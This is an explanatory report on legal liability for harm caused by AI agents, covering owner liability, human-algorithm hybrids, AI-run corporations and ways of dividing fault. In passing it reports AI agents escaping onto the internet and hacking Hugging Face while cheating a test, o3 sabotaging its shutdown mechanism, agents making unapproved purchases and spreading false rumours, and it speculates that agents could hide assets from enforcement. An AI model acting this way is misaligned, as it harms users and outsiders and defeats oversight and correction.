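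Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a similar approach. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and would then attribute that conduct to people. They conclude that this achieves the practical results that others seek by making AI systems legal persons. For a pair, the law could then treat the AI agent's conduct as intentional without recognizing the agent as a second party.

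### Sorting AI agents like dogs and wolves

All of these rules assume an owner the injured party can find. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose grading AI agents on how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far they respond to a person or company that can be held accountable for them. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they took the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves.

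| Class | Danger | Owner | Examples | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | The company or agency that runs it |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; software that ranks patients in an emergency room | The owner or manufacturer, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An AI agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code | Often nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
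| Wolf | High | No | An AI agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Possibly nobody under existing law |

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock argues that access to money makes an AI agent much more dangerous. Ana's agent would therefore be closer to a pit bull than a Pomeranian. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any AI agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner, as a dog does on its collar, and that a shop could let AI agents browse but not buy. Registering each member and their AI agents as a pair would give the cooperative a way to identify each agent's owner.

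Weinstock also expects some AI agents to have no owner in any useful sense. People may set an agent running and forget about it, or agents may delegate to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to a person. A cooperative can reduce the risk of forgotten agents by making members renew their registrations. Delegation is harder to address, because registering Ana's agent does not identify the agents that it calls on elsewhere.

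Calling an AI agent "domesticated" can mean that someone answers for it or that someone controls it, and either can be true without the other. Farrar's example of the wolf problem is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into the software platform Hugging Face. The agents were out of control, but they clearly belonged to OpenAI. Sponsors in Microsoft's Entra are in a milder version of this position, since they answer for AI agents whose settings they cannot change. Identifying an agent's owner tells the injured party whom to sue, but it does not make the agent obey, and it is of little use if the owner has no money.

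### When the liable party cannot pay

Economists reason that it would make little difference whether Ana or Ben was liable if Ben were rich and the two could, at no cost, make and enforce an agreement about who bears the loss. But employees often can't pay for the harm they do. If only Ben were liable for the $80,000 and he had $5,000, the supplier would lose at least $75,000, and Ana would have less reason to hire a careful buyer. Vicarious liability moves the loss to Ana, who probably has more money and who chooses, trains and supervises him.

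A person or company whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause is at least partly judgment-proof. Shavell (2005) shows that such a party takes too little care and engages in the risky activity too often.

A liable party that cannot pay for all the harm has less incentive to take care. Let H be the harm, A the party's assets, and Δp the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm. The precaution prevents an expected loss of Δp × H, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. But a party with assets below H can lose only A, so the precaution saves that party only Δp × A.

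Suppose a precaution, such as a service that checks large orders, costs $1,000 and cuts the risk of Ana's $80,000 loss by 5 percentage points. It is worth 0.05 × $80,000, or $4,000. If the AI agent were the only liable party and had only $5,000 of its own, the precaution would save it 0.05 × $5,000, or $250. An agent that cared only about its own money would therefore refuse to pay for it.

Making Ana liable helps only up to the value of her assets. If she has $30,000, she would spend up to $1,500 on the precaution, which is six times what the AI agent would spend but well short of $4,000. Counting the two as a pair does not increase the total assets when the AI agent's money is Ana's money.

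The effect on how often people take the risk can be just as large. Suppose that using the AI agent for a year without the precaution carries a 10% chance of the $80,000 loss. The expected harm is $8,000, but an owner with $5,000 expects to pay only $500. That owner would use the agent even if it saved them just $600 of work a year.

A negligence rule reduces the problem, because an owner who takes proper care is not liable. For example, a precaution might cost $400 and lower the risk of harm from 10% to 5%. If the owner with $5,000 must pay for any harm regardless of fault, the precaution saves them $250 in expected payments, so they skip it. Under negligence it saves them the full $500, so they buy it. This is an argument against making members pay for all the harm their AI agents cause. The drawback of negligence is that the supplier gets nothing when a careful owner's agent causes harm.

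Lawmakers can also require people to have a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before they start a risky activity. Few judgment-proof owners would buy insurance voluntarily. Full coverage for a 10% chance of losing $80,000 would cost at least $8,000 a year, and the owner with $5,000 would be paying mostly to protect the supplier. The cooperative could require insurance from anyone who registers an AI agent, though this might keep its poorest members from using one. A cheaper alternative is to limit the harm. If the ordering system enforced a total spending limit of $5,000, even a member with modest savings could cover the worst case.

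### What the calculation assumes about an AI agent

The $250 figure depends on the AI agent wanting to keep its money, understanding that a court could take it, and weighing that risk against the price of a precaution. People and companies do this imperfectly, but well enough for the model to be useful. An AI agent does it only if its design, training or instructions lead it to. An agent that aims only to keep Ana's shelves full might spend nothing on precautions, or the whole $5,000 if her instructions mentioned safety. Its potential liability need not affect either choice.

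Kolt (2026) doubts more generally that principals can control AI agents with the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement, because these agents can make decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. *How to Count AIs*, by contrast, predicts that companies run by AI agents will "respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability", but such companies do not yet exist.

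If Ana is liable for what her AI agent does, nobody needs to know how the agent itself responds to incentives. Liability gives her an ordinary reason to set limits, require approvals or choose another product. This approach is weaker when she can't foresee or control what the software does. If she has no practical way to lower the risk, making her liable may compensate the supplier, but the only precaution it encourages is using the agent less.

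### The company that trained the model

The developer can often do more about a flaw than any user. Suppose 40 members of the cooperative use the same product, and a repair would cut each member's risk of an $80,000 loss by 5 percentage points. The repair is worth $4,000 to each member and $160,000 to all 40. No member acting alone would pay more than their own $4,000 for it, and none of them can repair the model themselves. A rule that makes only members liable puts no direct pressure on the developer to make the repair.

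Agency law does not clearly cover the company whose training shaped an AI agent's behavior. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds that the law deals well with whoever deploys the agent, but that its extension to that company is uncertain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argued in December that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. In October, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for changes in the law to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

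Developers can also face claims for defective design, and California's statute bars both them and users from raising the autonomy defense. Hilbert considers existing law sufficient for most cases, but counts the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model among the gaps. Ana's supplier may also struggle to recover from the developer because American courts often reject product-liability claims for purely financial losses. A contract claim against Ana is much simpler, so she is likely to pay even if the flaw was in the model.

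In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Experts warned that American law might not cover AI agents that go rogue, and members of Congress were drafting bills. Until the law changes, an organization that wants developers to share the cost will probably have to put that in its contracts with them.

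## Could the pair itself, or a company around the agent, be the liable party?

When an AI agent causes harm, courts applying existing law look for a single person or company to hold liable, usually the owner and sometimes the developer. Two proposals would make a larger unit liable instead. Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner would sometimes attribute a harmful act to a human and an algorithm jointly. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would put AI agents inside a new kind of company. Injured parties could sue the company, which would have its own money.

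### Three kinds of failure

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, argue against using one liability rule for every algorithm. If operators were always liable, they would pay even for risks that programmers and manufacturers created. If every algorithm were a legal person, an injured party might still not know which of many algorithms to sue. They also reject separate rules for each type of product, because lawmakers would probably write them only for products that were politically controversial at the time. They propose three rules, and which one applies depends on how people and algorithms work together.

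| Type | Example | What goes wrong for the injured party | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single algorithm | An automated trading system cost a Hong Kong investor over $20 million on one day in 2018 | No human broke a duty | The user who delegated the task |
| Hybrid | Journalists and software together accuse an innocent company of tax offenses | Nobody can tell whether the humans or the software erred | Usually the producer first, who then recovers shares from the others |
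| Crowd | Trading algorithms reacted to one another and deepened the American "flash crash" of 2010 | Nobody can single out one responsible algorithm | A fund that the industry pays for |

The rule for single algorithms resembles an employer's vicarious liability. It applies when a user delegates a task that requires the algorithm to make its own decisions, and the algorithm breaches a duty in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain. The user is liable because they chose to delegate. Product liability still covers faults in programming and manufacture.

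This rule requires a change in the law, because only a legal person can breach a duty. Beckers and Teubner would therefore give algorithms a limited legal capacity, enough to make contracts for their users and to breach their users' obligations. They think courts could do this themselves, as courts have for some associations of people. Ana would then be liable for her AI agent's false warning about ladders just as she would be for Ben's.

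### Decisions that neither partner made alone

Their example of a hybrid is a fictionalized version of the Panama Papers investigation. Software marks, sorts and selects documents from a huge leak, and an international group of journalists reviews what it finds. If the journalists publish a story that falsely accuses a company, even though the software worked as its programmers intended and the journalists checked its results carefully, the company cannot point to any one wrongful act.

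The example combines two problems. Somebody may have made a mistake that nobody can trace, or everyone may have done their part properly and still produced a false story together. Better records could solve the first problem, but they would not help with the second, where there is no individual mistake to find.

For the second problem, Beckers and Teubner compare hybrids to organizations. The law already attributes decisions to a company regardless of which employee made them. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023), they argue that individual accountability fails in a similar way when human and algorithmic actions are too intertwined to separate. They expect the closest associations to have a division of labor, pooled resources and some allocation of powers, as an organization does. In a 2023 review of their book on the subject, García-Micó gives the example of a company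 board on which an algorithm votes.

Suppose such a board has two human directors and one algorithm. It buys a business only if a majority thinks the price is fair and a majority thinks the accounts are honest. One director doubts the price, the other doubts the accounts, and the algorithm doubts neither. There is a majority on each point, so the board buys the business, although both human directors thought it should not. The minutes record every vote, but it would be odd to say that either director, or the algorithm alone, decided to buy it.

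A court can attribute an act to a hybrid in order to compensate somebody, as it does with companies, without settling whether the hybrid really exists as a separate actor. Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that many economists reject the idea of such actors, holding that only individuals act and that a company is a set of contracts between them.

### Who pays for a hybrid

Under this remedy, the court first attributes the wrongful act to the hybrid as a whole. The injured party then has to prove that the joint decision was unlawful and caused the harm, but does not have to prove what each member contributed.

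A hybrid usually has no money, so in the second step the court passes the liability on to the people and companies behind it, including the producer, the programmers, the sellers and the human members of the hybrid. Each is responsible for a "network share" that depends on how much they benefit from and control the hybrid. Beckers and Teubner model this on market-share liability, which divides the cost among manufacturers according to their shares of the market. American courts developed that rule in the 1980s for victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol.

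If one company coordinates the network through its contracts, the injured party can claim from that company first, and the company can then recover the other members' shares from them. The coordinating company will usually be the producer of the algorithm, but in the journalism example it could also be the news organization.

Suppose a hybrid causes an $80,000 loss, and a court sets the producer's share at 70% and the user's at 30%. The producer pays the full $80,000 and can claim $24,000 back from the user. If the user has only $5,000, the producer loses the other $19,000. The rule protects the injured party from a user who cannot pay, and gives the producer a reason to care who uses its product. Setting the shares could be difficult, because the user may benefit most from the agent while the producer largely controls its behavior.

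Beckers and Teubner describe making the hybrid itself the holder of rights and debts as a possible future solution. But this would "break completely new ground" in the law of legal persons, and it would not help an injured party unless the hybrid had assets. A more cautious option would leave the law of persons alone and work out the participants' rights and duties from the shared purpose of their contracts. Beckers and Teubner prefer a middle course, in which the algorithm counts as one node of a network whose other members pay.

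### When one person owns the agent

Ana alone would be liable for her $80,000 order, as the agent's user, because the order would not count as the act of a hybrid. Beckers and Teubner apply their hybrid rule only if the rule for single algorithms does not fit, and here it fits because she had delegated the ordering. The rule for single algorithms would also cover most purchases and messages that an AI agent handles by itself.

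A hybrid is more plausible if the two work closely together. Suppose Ana and her AI agent spend a month writing a report on ladder safety for the other members. The agent collects complaints, Ana picks the serious ones, the agent summarizes them, and Ana edits the summaries. The report wrongly blames a rival supplier, and nobody can reconstruct how the error got into it.

Even then, the hybrid adds little if Ana is the only user and the law already makes her liable for the agent's mistakes. She is liable for her own conduct if she was careless, and as the agent's user if the agent made the mistake, so the supplier does not need to know which happened. The hybrid rule matters only if neither Ana nor the agent did anything wrong individually, or if Ana cannot pay and the supplier needs to claim from the producer.

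Attributing the report to both Ana and her agent would matter more under present law, where the supplier might lose simply because it could not show that the mistake was Ana's. With joint attribution, the supplier would not have to show that.

The boundary between the two rules would probably cause many disputes because it determines who pays first. Under the rule for single algorithms, Ana pays everything. Under the hybrid rule, the supplier can usually collect from the producer, and Ana owes only a share. Ana would therefore want to show that she and the AI agent worked closely together, while the producer would want to show that the agent acted alone. The producer would have a reason to keep detailed logs of who decided what, and Ana would benefit from confusing records.

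The hybrid also differs from the pair in a cooperative's bylaws. A cooperative would treat Ana and her AI agent as one so that she answers for everything the agent does. Beckers and Teubner use the hybrid to spread the cost beyond someone in Ana's position. If the cooperative copied their language into its bylaws, Ana could argue that she owed only part of the loss.

### Enterprise liability in companies and hospitals

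Many people who work with AI do so for an employer, and an injured party can often identify the employer more easily than the employee. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines what an enterprise must do to avoid liability. Mayrhofer's "enterprise" is the business that uses the AI, rather than Beckers and Teubner's wider network.

Mayrhofer focuses on liability for fault, mainly under German law. A business must carefully select, instruct and supervise the people who work for it, and in principle it has the same duties towards its AI systems. It must also coordinate the people and the systems. The law requires only measures that are "possible" and "reasonable", but it is hard for a court to know which measures qualify, so Mayrhofer turns to research on how people work with machines. People sometimes rely on an AI system too much and stop checking it, and sometimes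 distrust it and override it when it is right. An instruction to "check everything" may do little about over-reliance and could lead people to override correct outputs more often.

She uses driving to show why the combination can still be worthwhile. An automated driver may cause fewer accidents than a human on familiar roads, but in another country it may misread a new sign, whereas a human could stop and ask a pedestrian. A business that relies on a person for such cases has to make sure the person notices them and has time to act.

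Under German law, a business generally pays for harm its assistants cause only if the business itself was at fault, although the civil code presumes a breach of duty. French law is stricter on the business. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025, so these national differences remain. Where liability requires fault, a business that took every reasonable measure owes nothing, even if its staff and software together produced a harmful decision. The injured party would then receive compensation under Beckers and Teubner's hybrid rule.

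In a one-person business like Ana's, the same person has to organize the work and do the human half of it. Her duty to coordinate would mean, for example, arranging for the AI agent to hold large orders until she was awake.

In medicine, several organizations may share responsibility for one decision. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes treating the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of an AI system as a single enterprise. They would be strictly liable, so an injured patient would not have to prove that any of them was careless. The aim is to help patients recover damages and to give all three a reason to take precautions.

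At present, a patient can have trouble holding either the physician or the manufacturer liable. A physician's liability depends on what a reasonable physician would have done, which is hard to establish for a new and opaque system. The manufacturer of a medical product can often meet its duty to warn by informing the physician, and may then owe no duty directly to the patient. Proving a defect requires technical experts. In a case about a surgical robot, an American trial court refused to hear testimony from a physician who had experience with robotic surgery because he lacked technical knowledge of that system.

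Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of MedTech*, also considers common enterprise liability for medical AI that is opaque and keeps adapting. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, prefer a narrower rule. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their walls, because medical AI can perform well in one hospital and badly in another, so each hospital has to adapt and monitor it. If a developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs to do this, the liability would shift to the developer. Their rule puts the cost on whoever could have found the problem, which a fixed division of liability between the parties might not do.

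This condition would also suit an organization of pairs. If the developer of Ana's AI agent knows about a flaw and hides it, Ana is in the same position as a hospital that cannot see how its software works. The cooperative could ask developers to disclose known flaws, and approve only products whose developers accept liability for flaws they hide.

Sie objects in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch tort principles too far in order to deter and compensate. Logue would limit such liability in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* by asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. This limit excludes market losses from financial advice, because an adviser can't control the market and an insurer can't easily cover losses that hit many customers at once. But Logue would apply strict liability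 when an AI adviser fails to carry out a transaction properly. Ana's unwanted order is closer to that kind of failure than to a fall in the market, and she can reduce the risk with a spending limit.

Hospitals, their doctors and their suppliers can also use their ongoing contracts and insurance to divide the cost in advance. Ana probably accepted her developer's standard terms without negotiating. A rule that works well for a hospital might therefore leave her with a claim against the developer that she cannot afford to pursue.

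### A company run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib begin *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a network-mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the user's home has been connecting through nearby networks, including a defense contractor's. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the one that authorized the connection.

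They distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an AI agent's act to a human who may have to answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Registering Ana's AI agent in her name and recording a sponsor in Microsoft's Entra are both forms of thin identity.

"Thick" identity sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. For example, always punishing one identical twin for what the other does deters nobody if the guilty twin doesn't care about the innocent one. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. Seventeen copies of an AI agent might likewise share one goal or compete with one another, so a court may not know which to punish. An agent's model, instructions and memory may also be replaced over time, until it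 is unclear whether it is still the same agent.

Arbel and colleagues think holding owners liable is necessary but deters too little. An owner may be dead, abroad, judgment-proof or impossible to find. Even an owner who can pay may not know what an AI agent is about to do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law can make the company pay if it could have prevented the attack, but it would be strange if the killer faced no penalty, since the killer could have prevented the attack simply by not committing it.

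Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Humans own it and AI agents run it. Like other companies, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If Ana used one, it would work as follows:

1. Ana registers the A-corp and puts money into it. A public registry records her as the owner and gives the company a unique number.
2. An AI agent becomes its manager and receives a private digital key, which allows it to act for the company.
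3. The manager can give other AI agents limited permissions. One might be allowed to compare prices, and another to spend up to $100.
4. When an AI agent places an order, it presents a digital certificate. The supplier checks this against the registry, which can also show the agent's spending limit.
5. If the certificate is valid, the order legally belongs to the A-corp. The company cannot escape the contract by blaming one of its agents, because the law does not recognize the agents separately.

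This gives the supplier thin identity, since the supplier can trace the order to Ana. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone looking inside the AI agents. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. Its manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid conduct that could cost the company its assets in court. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste money and fail. The A-corps that survive should behave as though each had a single set of goals.

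Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations that make decisions through software, which provides part of the legal basis for A-corps. But Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough owners to use A-corps voluntarily, and think the law will eventually have to require them for AI agents that take significant actions in public. Businesses would also have a duty to check the certificates. A pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle cannot ask for a certificate first, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

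The certificate has a weakness in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. If an AI agent acts without one, the law treats the A-corp as having done nothing. The agent has to present a certificate to buy goods, because the seller will ask for it, but it can send a false message or break into a network without identifying itself. Legal penalties may discourage its owner from allowing this, but they don't help the injured party identify the owner.

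### Would AI agents respond to the threat of losing money?

The A-corp deters harm only if its AI managers change their behavior when a court can take the company's money. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI managers can do this without feelings or consciousness, because AI agents already adjust to obstacles and costs, for example by trying another method when one is too slow, and a legal penalty is another cost. They built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences of an action and see how language models respond.

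A simulation can show that a model considers a penalty it has learned about. That is weaker evidence about an AI agent at work, which may have to discover the risk itself and consider a lawsuit that is months away. An agent that aims only to keep Ana's shelves full may still ignore the penalty. Developers could train agents on the interests of a whole A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, but the deterrent would then depend on how well that training worked.

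The threat of losing resources can also provoke resistance. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as evidence that some models may care about copies of themselves. The experiments also suggest that an AI agent facing the loss of its company might try to hide the money or interfere with enforcement.

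The owner can also weaken the AI agent's incentive to protect the company's assets. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues accept that Ana could take all the money out as dividends and close the A-corp. An agent that expected this would have less reason to protect the assets. They suggest that an owner might let a successful agent spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Few small businesses would want to do that.

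Their second mechanism, the failure of badly run A-corps, does not require any agent to understand the law. But someone bears the losses each time a company fails, and Ana could then start another company with the same AI product. Competition would remove the flaw only if customers learned which products were responsible for the failures and stopped using them.

A more basic objection is that giving AI agents property could help dangerous ones gain power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such agents would seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. An agent that can prosper legally also has less to gain from breaking the law. They answer the concern that A-corps could control much of the economy by arguing that governments could tax A-corps and that humans would keep the vote. These replies assume that governments can still enforce their rules against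 A-corps that have become rich.

### Limited liability

Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for A-corps, so owners would normally risk only what they put in. Suppose Ana has $30,000 and puts $5,000 of it into an A-corp, which then orders the $80,000 of goods. If she had bought through an ordinary AI agent, the supplier could have pursued all $30,000. With the A-corp, it can collect only the $5,000 unless it finds a reason to hold Ana personally liable.

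They offer three defenses of limited liability. It encourages people to use A-corps, which makes their AI agents identifiable. Owners remain personally liable if they instruct an agent to do wrong or carelessly create a harmful one. And if an owner had no practical way to prevent the harm, making them pay more would not have deterred it.

The last argument leaves out the owner's decision to use the AI agent at all. A millionaire who puts $5,000 into an A-corp can lose only that $5,000 if they are not personally at fault, so limited liability gives a rich owner the same incentive as a judgment-proof one to use a risky agent too readily.

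Courts sometimes ignore the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues would encourage this when an A-corp has too little money for its activities, or when its owner mixes the company's money with their own. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that they cite, the court held that inadequate assets and insurance alone did not justify making the owner pay. A pedestrian injured by a taxi had alleged that the owner divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance.

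An owner of AI agents could divide them among ten A-corps in the same way. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a good reason to doubt that every copy of an agent would get its own company, but a weaker reason to doubt that an owner would set up ten. However, they say they are open to revising their position on limited liability, and that lawmakers could make owners fully liable if experience showed this was necessary.

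The effect on injured parties would depend on the type of claim. Ana's supplier, which can already claim the price of the order from her, would be worse off. A rival harmed by a false warning, who may get nothing today, could at least collect the $5,000 if the A-corp were liable. A minimum asset requirement or compulsory insurance would help both.

A supplier can also protect itself before agreeing to a contract by asking for payment in advance or a personal guarantee from Ana. The rival cannot do this, because it never chose to deal with her.

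Ana's cooperative could use the digital certificate without creating a company. Its ordering system could require every AI agent to present a certificate that names the responsible member and sets a spending limit. Ana would still be personally liable for the orders the system accepted from her agent. If the cooperative admitted A-corps as members, it would have to allocate votes by human owner, or Ana could gain a vote with every company she registered.

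## How can responsibility be divided inside the pair?

When a human-agent pair causes harm, the person the injured party sues does not necessarily bear the whole loss. A cooperative could let suppliers claim the full amount from Ana and still let her recover part of it from others. Her AI agent has no money, so in practice the loss is divided between Ana and the organizations that influenced what the agent did, which here are the developer that built it and the cooperative whose system accepted the order.

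### Splitting the $80,000

Suppose a court finds Ana 50% responsible for the supplier's loss because she set no spending limit. It finds the developer 30% responsible because the agent did not ask before making such a large purchase, and the cooperative 20% responsible because its ordering system did not flag the order. The rules for dividing responsibility this way come from tort law, which deals with harm outside contracts. If the supplier instead claims the price under a contract with Ana, she owes all of it, and the shares matter only if a bylaw or another contract adopts them.

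Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Ana owes $40,000, the developer $24,000 and the cooperative $16,000, and the supplier has to pursue all three to recover the full $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full amount from any one of them. Whoever pays can then claim the others' shares, which lawyers call contribution. If the developer pays the $80,000, it can claim $40,000 from Ana and $16,000 from the cooperative, which leaves it paying only its own $24,000 share.

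Indemnity shifts a party's whole loss to someone else. The law sometimes requires it, as when a manufacturer must reimburse an innocent shop that sold its defective product. A contract can require it too. If the bylaws made members indemnify the cooperative for their agents' orders, Ana would pay the cooperative's $16,000 as well as her own share, or $56,000 in total.

Several liability and joint and several liability lead to the same final division as long as everyone can pay. They differ when someone can't. Suppose Ana has only $30,000, which is $10,000 less than her share:

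| Rule | Ana loses | Developer loses | Cooperative loses | Supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $30,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several, supplier collects from the developer | $30,000 | $34,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, supplier collects from the cooperative | $30,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several with reallocation | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

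The last rule is one of five alternatives the American Law Institute gives for harm caused by several wrongdoers. It divides Ana's missing $10,000 between the other two in proportion to their shares, so the result no longer depends on whom the supplier chose to pursue.

American states differ on who should bear the risk that a party can't pay. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with joint and several liability and 14 with several liability. The other 29 use a modified rule, under which a party owes the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches a set percentage. If that percentage were 50%, only Ana would owe the whole $80,000, and the supplier would still lose $10,000 because she couldn't pay.

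Contribution is not available everywhere either. According to the same chart, Alabama lets an injured party collect everything from one wrongdoer but generally does not let that wrongdoer claim anything from the others. If the supplier collected the full $80,000 from the developer there, the developer would normally bear all of it. Where contribution is available, courts usually divide the loss equally or by fault, according to an economic analysis on FindLaw. Equal shares would be about $26,667 each, saving Ana more than $13,000.

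### If the developer's terms exclude liability

Suppose Ana can pay, but she accepted terms under which the developer is not liable to her for anything the agent does. The supplier never accepted those terms, so they ordinarily don't affect its claim against the developer. But they may prevent Ana from claiming contribution from the developer, if a court enforces them and reads them as covering such claims.

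Under joint and several liability, the amount Ana bears would then depend on whom the supplier pursued. If it collected the $80,000 from Ana, she could recover $16,000 from the cooperative but nothing from the developer, and would bear $64,000. If it collected from the developer, Ana would bear only her $40,000, because the exclusion blocks her claims against the developer but gives the developer no new claim against her. If she had also agreed to indemnify the developer, she would bear $64,000 in both cases. A cooperative that approves AI products for its members should therefore check for both exclusion and indemnity clauses.

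The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limits what such terms can do. It covers defective products, including software, that businesses place on the market after December 8, 2026. Businesses liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, and they can't use a contract to reduce what they owe the injured person. A manufacturer also can't reduce that amount by pointing to a third party's mistake, such as Ana's failure to set a limit.

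This would help a pedestrian injured by a machine that Ana's AI agent controlled, but it would not help Ana's supplier, a business with a purely financial loss. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, and damage to certain property and data. It leaves claims for contribution between the liable businesses to national law.

### A share for the AI agent

Some members may feel that the AI agent deserves its own share, since it chose the order. Suppose they lower Ana's share from 50% to 25% and assign the other 25%, or $20,000, to the agent. Under several liability, the supplier loses that $20,000 because the agent has no money. Under joint and several liability, Ana, the developer and the cooperative must cover it.

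A bond, which is a sum or a financial company's promise of a sum that is available only for claims, could cover part of the agent's share. With a $5,000 bond and several liability, the supplier would lose $15,000 instead of $20,000. The improvement is modest, but the supplier could collect the $5,000 without first finding out whether Ana had any savings.

The bond's effect on everyone else depends on who provides it. If Ana deposits $5,000 of her own money, the pair is no richer, but she can't spend it before a claim arrives. A surety company that issues a bond for her will usually pay the claim and then seek repayment from her, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss in return for premiums. If the developer provides the bond, some of the cost falls on the company that can repair the product. A $5,000 bond works best with a total spending limit of $5,000, because the bond then covers everything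 the agent can spend. It offers much less protection against a false warning about a rival's ladders, because a spending limit doesn't cap that kind of harm.

One proposed standard for AI agents that sell services would hold the provider's fee in escrow until someone had checked the work. If the task involved moving the customer's money, the customer could also buy coverage, and the provider would post collateral. According to Fortune (2026), the standard's designers compare it with performance bonds in construction and clearinghouses in financial markets. These arrangements mainly protect the agent's customer, so Ana's supplier would need a bond that outsiders could claim on.

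Insurers are also entering this market. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) cites a liability policy for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced in March 2026. Ana would have to check whether such a policy covered an unwanted purchase, because an insurer might treat the price as her own business debt. Yao also warns that insurance can make people less careful if it ignores how they use their agents, and suggests lower premiums for agents with good safeguards.

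### Dividing fault by who planned the act

Yao would base the 50%, 30% and 20% shares on how the person and the AI agent planned the harmful step. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes acting together as having plans that fit together, with each person intending to reach the goal through what the other does. Yao does not think AI agents share plans in this full sense. But people often treat them as if they did, and harm can follow when the agent's steps stop matching what its user has in mind.

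A court would examine the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's messages, actions and approvals. It would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

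Ana set the goal of keeping her shelves full, and ordering supplies relates to that goal. Her account had no spending limit, so the agent technically had permission, but it committed her to $80,000 without asking. Yao would classify this as collaborative planning in which the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

For such cases, Yao borrows the rule for independent contractors. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Ana would not automatically be responsible for how the agent restocked her shelves. The developer might be at fault for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Ana would bear more responsibility if she had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to buy.

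Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that Heyneman's general request should not count as permission for a five-figure commitment.

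The result changes if the agent adopts a new goal. If Ana's agent had started buying goods to speculate on their price, the purchases would not have been a means of keeping her shelves full. Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to an employee's frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

Sometimes the AI proposes an action and the person carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would expect professionals to check such advice, but would shift some of the fault to the developer if its product presented invented cases as real and gave no warning. If the person controls every step, the AI is only a tool, and ordinary product law applies.

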